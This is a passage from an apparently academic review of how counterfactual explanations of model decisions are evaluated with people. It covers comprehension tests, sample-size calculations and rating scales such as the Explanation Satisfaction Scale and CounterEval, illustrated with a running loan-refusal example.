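Confidence under dropout is the network's average probability for the class over many runs, each with a different random set of neurons switched off. Substitutability measures how well a simple classifier performs when trained on the 50 counterfactuals, relative to one trained on 50 carefully chosen real digits.

People made much larger changes than every generator except Revise, which builds its images with a generative model. The students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than the other three generators. People also tended to add strokes rather than erase them, and they added meaningful parts. For example, when the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, they drew rotor blades, while the generators altered a few scattered pixels. In the network's internal representation, the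 human versions were closer to typical members of the correct class than any generator's.

These results support Van Looveren and Klaise's assumption but not their score, IM1. People do move toward typical members of the foil class, but their digits have an IM1 of 0.98 and the best generator's have 1.00, a tiny gap for images that look so different. On the doodles, Revise had a better IM1 than people (0.99 versus 1.02). LOF ranks Revise far above people on digits, although the network classified Revise's images with the least confidence. Confidence under dropout is the only score in the table that clearly separates human from machine counterfactuals.

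The study has limits that matter for explanations of decisions. The students knew the correct label of the image they were repairing, and the natural way to repair a bad 5 is to draw a better 5. They couldn't see the network's decision boundary, so even those who tried to make the smallest change could only guess how much was enough. Averaging 42 drawings also removes individual quirks, which probably makes the human versions look more typical than any one person's drawing.

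The researchers conclude that people prefer explanations based on prototypes, but they measured only what people produce. They did not measure which explanations people would choose, or whether the explanations help people learn about a model, which is the subject of the comprehension studies. In the loan case, someone asked to edit the refused application until it deserved approval might well describe a typical approved applicant, but the applicant herself would be more interested to hear that an income of $58,750 was enough.

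## Comprehension studies: testing what users learn about the model

Comprehension studies test people with questions about the model that have right and wrong answers, then compare the scores of those who received different explanations. They use tests because asking an applicant whether she understands a lender's model may not reveal whether she can predict its decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite evidence that people overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms.

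### Predicting decisions and changing them

The simplest test is forward simulation, in which a participant reads the explanation of one refusal and then predicts the model's decisions on new loan applications. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the model refuses an applicant whom any sensible lender would approve, "refusal" is still the correct answer.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested counterfactual simulation in *Rules or Weights?* by asking participants to choose one attribute of a wine or a mushroom and change its value with a slider. Participants succeeded if the model then put the altered case in the other class.

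It is hard to say what someone would score by guessing on this task. Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes from 30 to 80, debts from 0 to 50 and credit scores from 550 to 850. Someone who picks a feature at random and sets it to a random value will get the refused applicant approved about 36% of the time. Someone who knows only that lenders like high incomes can always get her approved by raising her income to 80, but this overshoots the boundary by $21,250 and doesn't show that they know where the boundary is. Reporting each participant's excess distance, as Mayne and colleagues did for language models, would reveal the overshoot.

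People seem to find it harder to change a model's decision than to predict it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found lower accuracy on the counterfactual task, and Warren and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same pattern. The accuracy gap is weak evidence by itself, since someone guessing would score 50% on a balanced prediction task and may score far less on the counterfactual task. But in one of the earlier studies, people also took longer to answer counterfactual questions and rated them harder.

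Participants sometimes avoid the reasoning that the task is supposed to test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked, and some repeated a change they had made to an earlier case. The team later fitted a model of human reasoning to a larger group's answers and estimated that, with one type of explanation, people used this strategy in about 43% of counterfactual trials, even though it was the least accurate.

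In a third kind of test, people make a choice, see the result with an explanation, and choose again over many rounds. If the explanations teach them something, their results should improve faster than those of other groups. This resembles applying again after a rejection, but the results don't distinguish someone who understands the system from someone who follows its suggestions.

### Choosing the questions

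If the lender refuses 80% of applicants, a participant who always answers "refusal" will score 80% on a random sample of cases. Warren et al. and Bin Rawshan et al. therefore used equal numbers of each decision, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%.

Equal numbers don't rule out subtler shortcuts. Suppose a participant reads counterfactual A and concludes that an income of 60 is enough for anyone:

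| Income | Debt | Credit score | z | Model's decision | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 25 | 640 | 0.26 | Approval | Approval |
| 55 | 25 | 640 | −0.30 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 62 | 40 | 640 | −1.24 | Refusal | Approval |
| 45 | 10 | 690 | 1.40 | Approval | Refusal |

This participant would get full marks on a test of cases like the top two. Adding the other two lowers the score to 50%, because in those cases high income and approval don't occur together. Test designers need to balance the cases this way for every shortcut they can think of.

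Researchers also need to choose how close the test cases are to the decision boundary. If every applicant is either rich and debt-free or poor and heavily in debt, most people will answer almost perfectly and explanations can barely raise the scores, which is called a ceiling effect. If every case lies almost on the boundary, most answers will be guesses. A pilot without explanations can show whether the questions leave room for improvement.

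Some tests, such as the one Warren and colleagues used, offer a "don't know" button, which makes the score depend on participants' confidence. Someone who knows the answers to 6 of 12 two-option questions scores 50% if she chooses "don't know" for the rest, and 75% on average if she guesses. An explanation that made people more confident without teaching them anything could therefore raise their scores. Requiring an answer to every question avoids this, as does reporting the number of "don't knows" separately.

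When the subject is familiar, participants can also answer from prior knowledge. Most people know that lenders prefer applicants with high incomes and low debts, so they could do fairly well on the loan test without reading any explanation. A control group shows how well people do on prior knowledge alone. Researchers can also hide the subject. In their think-aloud study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues labelled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't use what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

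Another option is to include cases where the model makes a mistake. Someone who relies on prior knowledge will predict the correct decision, while someone who has learned how the model behaves will predict the mistake. These cases can also reveal harm that a test using only correct decisions would miss. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour but made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

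Questions should be worded so that they are clearly about the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out that most AI systems capture only associations in data, so their counterfactuals should not be read as statements of cause and effect in the world. For example, researchers should ask participants "Would this lender approve the loan?" rather than "Could this applicant afford the loan?", which is about the applicant's finances.

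### Reading the explanation or remembering it

Researchers must also decide whether participants can see the explanation while they answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested both arrangements with 340 people. Some received Rules, a small decision tree that approximates the model. Others received Weights, a list of factors by which to multiply each attribute, and a third group received a mixture. Rules and Weights describe the model as a whole and are not counterfactual explanations, but the effect of hiding them is relevant to any comprehension test.

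On mushrooms, people with Rules correctly predicted 78.7% of the model's decisions when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they couldn't. On wine, they scored 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people with Weights. Which explanation worked better therefore depended on both the subject and whether people could see the explanation. Rules led to more correct predictions than Weights on mushrooms with explanations visible (78.7% to 65.6%), but fewer on wine with explanations hidden (63.9% to 72.3%).

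Whether participants can see the explanation during the test should depend on what the explanation is for. A refused applicant can reread the lender's letter, so it is reasonable to test her with the explanation in view. A loan officer who has to anticipate the model's decisions all day needs to remember how it works, so testing him without the explanation makes more sense.

Keeping explanations visible during the test adds the risk that participants copy the answer. A participant who reads that an income of 60 would have led to approval can simply repeat this when asked about an income of 60. That question tests reading, which may be worth testing, but a question about an income of 55 or a debt of 40 requires inference.

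### Counterfactual against causal explanations

The comparison group also affects what an experiment can show. Participants who receive no explanation have less to read and may pay less attention. Researchers can control for this by giving the comparison group an uninformative message of similar length. Differences between two informative explanations are likely to be smaller and so harder to detect.

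Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with both an uninformative message and a causal explanation. They invented an app called SafeLimit that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. The 127 participants first judged 40 people. After each answer, they saw the app's decision and a message that varied by group:

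- The counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit had he drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- The control group read only that John was over the limit.

All groups then judged 40 new people without seeing any decisions or messages. Since the control group had also seen 40 worked examples, the experiment measured what the explanations added to the examples.

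Over both phases, average accuracy was 63.6% for the counterfactual group, 61.4% for the causal group and 59.0% for the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it was about the same size in both phases. Participants answered before they saw the explanation for each case, so even in the first phase any benefit must have come from the explanations of earlier cases.

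These scores are low for a test on which guessing gives 50%, probably because of how the researchers chose the cases. They used only people for whom changing one feature would reverse the model's decision, and asked participants to consider that feature. Many of the cases were therefore close to the decision boundary.

The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was 2.2 percentage points. Given how widely individual scores varied, a study would need about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and this one had 41 and 43. The experiment therefore can't tell us whether the two are equally good. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), lists it alongside two separate experiments with 136 and 211 participants, and concludes from all three that counterfactual explanations slightly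 improve on causal ones. (Publications on this work give different participant numbers because they cover different experiments.)

The type of feature made a clearer difference. People were more accurate on the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, than on most of the continuous ones, and their accuracy improved between the phases only on the categorical features. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is due to the number of possible values. Their cases included 60 drinking times and 36 weights but only 4 amounts of alcohol, and accuracy in the second phase fell as the number of values rose. They recommend that methods use categorical features when there is a choice.

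The selection of cases may also explain the advantage of categorical features. The gender questions used only cases in which switching the person's gender reversed the decision. The same drinks give a woman a higher alcohol level than a man of the same weight, so every woman in these questions was over the limit and every man was under it. Anyone who noticed this could answer all of them correctly. The stomach questions would have had a similar pattern, but no rule that simple works for every weight question. Scores on the two categorical features rose whatever message people had read, as expected if some participants learned the pattern from the examples. The advantage may therefore be smaller in a test without this shortcut.

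*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* adds four experiments with 731 people, on drinking and driving and on the less familiar subject of chemical safety. When participants predicted the AI's decisions, counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy no more than causal ones did. When participants made their own decisions, counterfactual explanations helped more than causal ones. Learning a subject from a model's explanations therefore seems to differ from learning to predict the model, so the two need separate studies.

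### Learning to feed aliens

A common assumption is that people learn more from counterfactuals that resemble real cases (see the section on plausibility). *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this with a game in which players could have no prior knowledge. Players keep a pack of aliens and feed them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good diet makes the pack grow and a bad one shrinks it. One plant makes the pack grow, but only if the diet has the right amount of either of two others. The remaining two plants have no effect.

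Each player started with 10 aliens and fed them 12 times. After every second feeding, the game showed the player's last two diets along with diets that would have worked better. For one group, these were the closest counterfactuals. For the other group, they came only from the model's training data, which was Kuhl and colleagues' version of plausibility. They had trained the model on a small sample of the possible diets so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ.

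Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones, contrary to the study's hypothesis. The difference between the groups grew over the game, and by the last two rounds the players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs. The gap was about 1.1 standard deviations in the final round. The groups' ratings of the explanations did not differ.

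Kuhl and colleagues offer several reasons. The players were new to the alien world and couldn't tell a likely diet from an unlikely one, so plausibility as the study defined it had no meaning for them. The plausible diets also differed more from what players had just tried, which may have made them harder to learn from. And players may find it more motivating to be told they were close than to be told to change everything.

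Pack size is an imperfect measure of learning, however, because growth compounds. If two players each have 10 aliens with six rounds left, and one pack grows by 20% each round while the other grows by 10%, they finish with about 30 and 18 aliens. A small difference in diet quality therefore produces a large difference in final pack size, and a lucky choice in the middle of the game still affects the result. The growth rate in each round would better measure what a player knew at the time.

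After the game, Kuhl and colleagues tested the players' explicit knowledge by asking which plants mattered. Players who had seen plausible counterfactuals classified an average of 3.2 of the five plants correctly, compared with 2.9 for those who had seen the closest counterfactuals and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the plausible group did significantly better than chance. When asked which plants did not matter, both groups beat chance by similar margins. The closest counterfactuals may therefore have helped people improve their diets without helping them understand why the diets worked.

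Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of the 100 people they recruited, mostly for careless answers, which left 40 players in one group and 34 in the other. They excluded a few of them for repeating the same diet without improving, which partly depends on how well a player learned. Criteria unrelated to the outcome are safer.

The result may not apply to loans. Applicants know roughly what a typical borrower looks like, so a realistic example might help them more than it helps a player feeding aliens in the game. The game's model also predicts a growth rate and has no decision boundary, so the study can't show whether people learn more from a counterfactual on the boundary or from one well past it.

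### Giving people more information

Reading counterfactuals A, B and C together would give the applicant a rough idea of how one feature can substitute for another, which she couldn't learn from any of them alone.

Bove and colleagues (2023) ran a loan experiment to test whether several counterfactuals are better than one. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, people understood more when they saw several counterfactuals on cards, both by their own judgement and on objective questions. This is to be expected, since the larger set includes the smaller one. The result doesn't show whether the counterfactual form made the difference. A study could test that by comparing three counterfactuals with three ordinary approved applications.

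VanNostrand and colleagues replaced the single point with a region. The lender might tell the applicant that any income from 59 to 80 would have led to approval, with her other details unchanged, rather than giving only the figure of 60. The team trained a model on public loan data and generated explanations with a method that guarantees approval throughout the region. They assigned 252 people to six groups. Each group saw either points or regions, presented as numbers, sentences or pictures. Each person answered 12 questions about using the explanations to get a loan.

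Regions led to significantly higher accuracy, more confidence and higher self-rated understanding than points. Presentation style affected how long people took but not how much they understood.

Regions have an advantage partly because users can look up the answer. As VanNostrand and colleagues note, someone with a region can judge a new application by checking whether it falls inside. An applicant who knows that 59 to 80 is enough can see that 59 will do, whereas one who has only seen the figure 60 has to guess. Whether this counts as understanding depends on the purpose. An applicant deciding how big a raise to ask for needs exactly this information. But from a region that covers only income, she learns no more about how the model treats debt than she would from A, so a test of general understanding should include questions about cases outside the region.

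Another way to improve explanations is to let users influence them. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the alien game to test this. Each player had to correct one alien's unhealthy diet within a time limit, and each leaf took time to find. One group received explanations from UFCE, a method based on user feedback, another received them from DiCE, and a control group received none.

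The UFCE group performed best and understood more. It also followed the suggestions significantly more often than the DiCE group, which makes its better performance difficult to interpret, because players who copy good advice will do well whether or not they understand it. A final round without suggestions would help distinguish understanding from copying. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, because DiCE accepts some user input too and the methods search for counterfactuals differently.

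### Why do the results conflict?

Warren and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions, and an earlier study found they helped people play the alien game better. Other experiments found no benefit. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on insulin doses for diabetics, in which neither of two types of contrastive explanation helped people predict the system's advice. Participants who received contrastive rules still felt they understood the system better. Suffian and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues in which people did equally well with counterfactual explanations and simple descriptions.

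The studies' results differ partly because their comparison groups differ. Compared with a causal explanation that mentions the same feature, a counterfactual adds only one number, such as the 3 units that John should have drunk, so its benefit is bound to be smaller than that of an explanation compared with no information. Control groups that see many decisions can also work out much of the model themselves, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

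What users learn also depends on the task. Kuhl and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Lim and colleagues, also with abstract material, in which people given what-if explanations did no better than people given none. They suggest that their own players learned more because they had a goal and could act on each explanation, while Lim's participants read one explanation after another and took a test later. This may explain part of the difference, but Warren and colleagues also tested people in a separate phase at the end and did find a benefit.

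Familiar subject matter might make explanations easier to use. VanNostrand and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations improved people's objective understanding when the predictions were about reoffending. When the predictions were about types of forest, which are less familiar to most people, the explanations improved only people's sense of understanding. But Dai and colleagues found no benefit in either an agricultural or an abstract setting, so familiarity can't fully explain when explanations help.

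The shape of the model may also affect how much people learn. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, Weights did better on wine, where the attributes have a fairly linear effect, and Rules did better on mushrooms, where the relationships are less linear. A counterfactual may teach people more about a model like the lender's, in which an extra $1,000 of income always adds the same amount to z, than about one in which the effect of income depends on all the other attributes. Few of these studies varied the model, so this is still a guess.

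Some of the conflict may also be due to chance, because many of the studies are too small to detect the differences they tested for.

### How many people does a test need?

Suppose the lender expects applicants who read one kind of explanation to answer 70% of the questions correctly, and hopes that a new kind will raise this to 78%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of independent answers needed in each group is

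n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The first bracket comes from the threshold and the power, and the second measures how much the answers vary. For 0.78 and 0.70, the result is 468 answers per group.

If each person answers 12 questions, 39 people would provide 468 answers, but this isn't enough because the answers are not independent. Someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With m answers per person, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of

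1 + (m − 1) · ρ

For 12 answers and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The lender needs 468 × 2.1 = 983 answers, or 82 people per group. Other assumptions give different numbers of people:

| Answers per person | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 135 | 153 | 223 |
| 12 | 61 | 82 | 168 |
| 40 | 35 | 58 | 149 |

Longer tests reduce the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, even a test with unlimited questions would require 47 people per group, because extra questions only provide more information about the same people. Long tests also tire participants.

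The correlation is hard to know in advance, so it is best to estimate it from a pilot. The spread of scores in the experiment by Warren and colleagues implies a value of only 0.01 or 0.02, probably because many answers were close to guesses. The correlation will be higher on a test where people differ more in ability.

The number of people needed depends most on the size of the difference. To detect an improvement from 70% to 74%, the lender would need about 345 people per group with 12 questions each, roughly four times as many as for an improvement to 78%. VanNostrand and colleagues also asked 12 questions, and had about 84 people for each style of presentation. If each person's answers were correlated at around 0.1, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of eight points between two styles but could easily have missed one of four. Suffian and colleagues had 46 people across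 their two explanation groups. If the groups were about equal, comparing them would have 80% power only for differences of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a change in explanations.

The analysis also has to account for the correlation between answers from the same person. Treating 983 answers from 82 people as if they came from 983 people will produce too many significant differences. Warren and colleagues avoided this by calculating one accuracy score per person for each feature and phase and using a test for repeated measurements. Kuhl and colleagues and Bin Rawshan and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which estimate the differences between people along with the effect of the explanations.

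Finally, the lender should expect to lose participants. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26% of theirs, and at that rate the lender would have to recruit 111 people per group to keep 82. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and turned away 300 who failed questions about the interface and the explanations. Such screening makes the data cleaner. But the lender has to send its letters to every refused applicant, including those who would have failed the screening, so accuracy is probably higher in a screened sample than it would be among real applicants.

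## Rating scales: asking users to judge explanations

Comprehension tests take a long time to write and don't measure qualities that are partly matters of opinion, such as whether a $20,000 raise seems achievable. The usual alternative is a rating scale, a set of statements (called items) that people rate, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

### Building and checking a scale

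A single answer is a noisy measurement, because people misread statements and hesitate between neighbouring numbers. Researchers therefore write several items about each quality and add up the answers. Each item should cover only one quality, since someone who finds an explanation clear but useless can't sensibly rate the statement "The explanation was clear and useful".

Adding the answers makes sense only if the items measure the same quality. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different items move together. For M items,

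α = M / (M − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Suppose five applicants read counterfactual A and rate three statements about it:

| Applicant | "I understand the refusal" | "It has enough detail" | "It is useful to me" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

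The item variances add up to 4.0, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 4.0/10.0) = 0.90. If the answers were unrelated, the totals would also have a variance of about 4.0, and alpha would be near zero. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.7.

A low alpha can be a sign that items don't belong together. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024), three items about "compactness" had an alpha of only 0.49, and dropping one raised it to 0.52. A high alpha is weaker evidence that items do belong together, because you can also get one by asking the same question in three slightly different ways or by adding items. If items correlate at 0.3 on average, three of them give an alpha of about 0.56 and 18 give about 0.89.

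Alpha also can't show how many different qualities the items measure. For this, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities (factors) that would account for the correlations between answers. With one factor, the model for each item is

answer = loading × factor + remainder

If all variables are standardised, two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Exploratory factor analysis estimates the number of factors and the loadings. Confirmatory factor analysis then tests that structure, preferably on new data, as *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes.

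Studies of explanations have found different numbers of factors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found three in a survey of 286 people, including transparency and usability. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga et al., 2024) sorted 18 items into four dimensions, but one factor dominated the answers of its 238 participants. Every item loaded well on its assigned dimension, but this is weak evidence for four dimensions because it would also happen if all four were the same.

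### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The best-known scale comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, so the scale is meant to measure a feeling. They drafted nine items and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. The team dropped an item about irrelevant details after many of them found it confusing.

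In the remaining eight items, users judge whether they understand how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. They also judge whether the explanation tells them how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

The dropped item was the only one where agreement meant dissatisfaction. Without such an item, researchers can't distinguish a satisfied user from someone who ticks "agree" for every item regardless of what it says.

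The evidence for the scale is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 but don't say whose answers it is based on. If it comes from the 35 experts' opinions of the items, it doesn't show that users answer consistently. They also report an average inter-item correlation of 0.71, which would normally give an alpha near 0.95, not 0.86.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones by asking eight volunteers to rate explanations of things like cruise control. The bad versions were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p < 0.08). Eight items scored from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40, so the volunteers probably used the nine-item draft. Hoffman and colleagues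 conclude that the scale is valid, which seems premature.

Later checks of the scale gave mixed results. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an adequate alpha of 0.75. But when Wijekoon and colleagues asked 13 experts which items were relevant to a user's whole experience with an explainable system, only ten chose "The experience was satisfying". This was just under the usual cutoff of 78%, so the team lowered the cutoff to 75% to keep the item. Versions of the scale also differ. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses eight items, while the table in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists seven, leaving out the one on when to trust the system. Anyone comparing studies should therefore use averages per item instead of totals, and check the wording.

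Some items on the scale also don't suit counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual A explains one refusal, so it can't show the applicant how accurate the lender's model is, and she doesn't need to know how to use the model. Low marks on the items about accuracy and use would not make A a bad counterfactual.

### CounterEval: 30 scenarios and eight qualities

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, collected ratings on scales designed for counterfactuals. Their dataset, CounterEval, contains 30 scenarios, each with a person, an outcome and a counterfactual explanation. In one, a 31-year-old woman at increased risk of diabetes learns that she would not be at risk if her glucose fell from 173 to 130 and her insulin rose from 160 to 181.

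The team started from the output of real counterfactual methods and altered some of it to get a wider range of quality. Some explanations recommend the impossible, such as a different age, and others make changes that contradict each other. After a pilot with 15 volunteers, the team recruited 206 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated all 30 scenarios on eight qualities:

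| Quality | Wording | Mean | Range of scenario averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome" | 3.02 | 1.40 to 5.21 |
| Feasibility | "The actions suggested by the explanation are practical, realistic to implement and actionable" | 3.27 | 1.34 to 5.11 |
| Consistency | The parts of the explanation are "logically coherent and do not contradict each other" | 3.69 | 1.77 to 5.43 |
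| Completeness | "The explanation is sufficient in explaining the outcome" | 3.38 | 1.78 to 5.33 |
| Trust | "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome" | 3.16 | 1.42 to 5.32 |
| Understandability | "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well" | 4.82 | 3.92 to 5.58 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased towards different groups and "does not operate on sensitive features" | 3.89 | 1.61 to 5.42 |
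| Complexity | The explanation has "an appropriate level of detail and complexity" | −0.26 | −1.03 to 0.84 |

Complexity runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with the best value at 0. The other scales run from 1 to 6.

The "understandability" rating covers only how an explanation is phrased. The team deliberately made every explanation easy to read, so even the lowest-scoring scenario averaged 3.92. A user who follows the wording may still be unable to predict the model's decisions.

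Respondents who rate "trust" are in effect judging whether the counterfactual is valid, which they can't check without the model. They can only rely on their own beliefs about diabetes, so they may give a low rating to an accurate explanation of a model that behaves unexpectedly.

Each quality also has only one item, so nobody can calculate an alpha for it.

### What predicts satisfaction?

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used these data to see which qualities go with overall satisfaction. After excluding 10 respondents for poor-quality answers, they had 196 people and 5,880 sets of ratings. They fitted a linear regression, which predicts satisfaction as a weighted sum of the other seven ratings, then fitted it again without feasibility and trust:

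| | Coefficient, all seven ratings | Coefficient without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.358 | |
| Trust | 0.362 | |
| Completeness | 0.170 | 0.413 |
| Consistency | 0.067 | 0.322 |
| Complexity | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Fairness | 0.017 | 0.182 |
| Understandability | −0.069 | −0.082 |
| Variance in satisfaction explained | 76% | 58% |

A coefficient of 0.358 means that a feasibility rating one point higher goes with a satisfaction rating about 0.36 points higher if the other ratings stay the same. Suppose the refused applicant gives counterfactual A 2 for feasibility and 5 for trust, gives B 4 for both, and otherwise rates them equally. The model predicts she will be 0.35 points more satisfied with B (2 × 0.358 − 0.362).

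People plausibly like advice that they can follow and expect to work, but part of the result follows from the wording. An explanation can hardly be effective at showing "how to reach a different outcome" if its changes wouldn't bring that outcome about, so anyone who rates trust low should also rate satisfaction low.

The coefficients also depend heavily on which ratings are in the model. Without feasibility and trust, the completeness coefficient more than doubles and the consistency coefficient grows almost fivefold. Domnich and colleagues take the remaining 58% as evidence that the other qualities matter too, but it could equally mean that the other ratings contain much of the same information as feasibility and trust.

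Understandability ratings hardly varied between scenarios and overlapped with the other ratings, so their small negative coefficient does not mean that people dislike clear writing.

### Too simple, too complex and the straight line

Domnich and colleagues describe complexity as at least partly independent of the other qualities, and suggest that more detail does not necessarily reduce satisfaction. Their methods are poorly suited to testing this. Suppose satisfaction averages 5 when an explanation is just right, 4 when it is one step too simple or too complex, and 3 when it is two steps off. If errors in both directions are equally common, a linear model would fit a flat line and find no effect, even though complexity completely determines satisfaction here.

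The actual ratings show signs of this pattern. Highly satisfied answers cluster near 0 on the complexity scale, and dissatisfied ones are more common at the extremes. Factor analysis also relies on linear correlations, so the near-zero loading of complexity on the main factor has the same weakness. Other studies also suggest that complexity matters. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction.

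The fix is to replace the raw complexity rating with its distance from 0, or to add a squared term. This might not improve the predictions much. Domnich and colleagues also tried a random forest, which can fit curves, and it predicted satisfaction no better than the straight-line model. Complexity could still affect satisfaction, because the other ratings may already capture most of its effect.

### How certain are the coefficients?

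The regression treats its 5,880 rows as independent, but they come from only 196 people and 30 scenarios. Some people rate everything highly, and some scenarios have quirks that affect everyone's ratings. The reported standard errors, about 0.01 for each coefficient, are therefore probably too small.

Each scenario has 196 ratings. If scenarios accounted for 5% of the variation that the model leaves unexplained, then by the formula from the section on comprehension studies, the variance of an estimate could grow by a factor of up to 1 + 195 × 0.05 = 10.75, and its standard error by a factor of about 3.3. With that increase, the coefficient for feasibility would still be 11 standard errors from zero, but the one for consistency would be only 1.9 and no longer significant. The main results therefore look safe, but the small coefficients could lose significance. A mixed-effects model with terms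 for both people and scenarios would show whether they do.

A fairer test of the model is to predict ratings for scenarios it has never seen. The linear model explained 72% of the variance in this test, compared with 74% when the team held out random rows. But the results varied much more between rounds, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of 1, because they depend heavily on which six of the 30 scenarios are in the test.

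Domnich and colleagues also report that people with machine-learning experience (p = 0.030) or a medical background (p = 0.016) rated explanations differently. However, they tested six background characteristics, and neither p-value is below 0.008, the threshold under a standard correction for six tests.

### One overall impression

When the team ran a factor analysis on the seven ratings, one factor accounted for 40.5% of the variance. Feasibility, consistency, trust, fairness and completeness loaded on it at 0.63 to 0.79. The 40.5% understates how much the ratings have in common, because the team's rotation spread variance across three factors. The printed loadings imply that a single factor before rotation would account for about 52%.

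One explanation for the correlations is a halo effect, in which people form an overall impression and answer every question from it. The questionnaire may have encouraged this by always asking about the qualities in the same order, starting with satisfaction. But the qualities may also be related. For example, advice to change one's place of birth is infeasible, arguably unfair and unlikely to help, so it deserves low ratings on all three qualities.

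Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found an even stronger overlap. They asked 166 people to compare two ways of explaining why an AI system had flagged a product review as fake. After allowing for measurement noise, satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96, so separate scores for these qualities would be almost redundant. Mental effort was the only exception, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35.

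People can keep some ratings separate. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), items about clarity, satisfaction with a choice and the difficulty of choosing formed distinct groups. Those items are about different things (an explanation, a product and a decision), whereas CounterEval's eight questions are all about the same explanation.

CounterEval's data could help test for a halo effect. One could split the respondents in half and use one half's average feasibility rating for each scenario to predict the other half's average satisfaction rating. If the relationship remained strong, individual halos couldn't fully explain it, since no one's satisfaction rating would be paired with their own feasibility rating.

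### Satisfied users who have learned little

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They call an explanation placebic if it sounds like an explanation but adds no information, and actionable if it contains something new that could improve the user's understanding. For the loan refusal, "Applicants with a stronger profile would have been approved" would be placebic.

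In the study, 189 people in three groups of 63 chose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on 10 cases and saw the best answer after each. The first group got no explanations. The second got placebic explanations, which give no real reason, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits. The third was told why the answer was best, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did 10 test cases without help.

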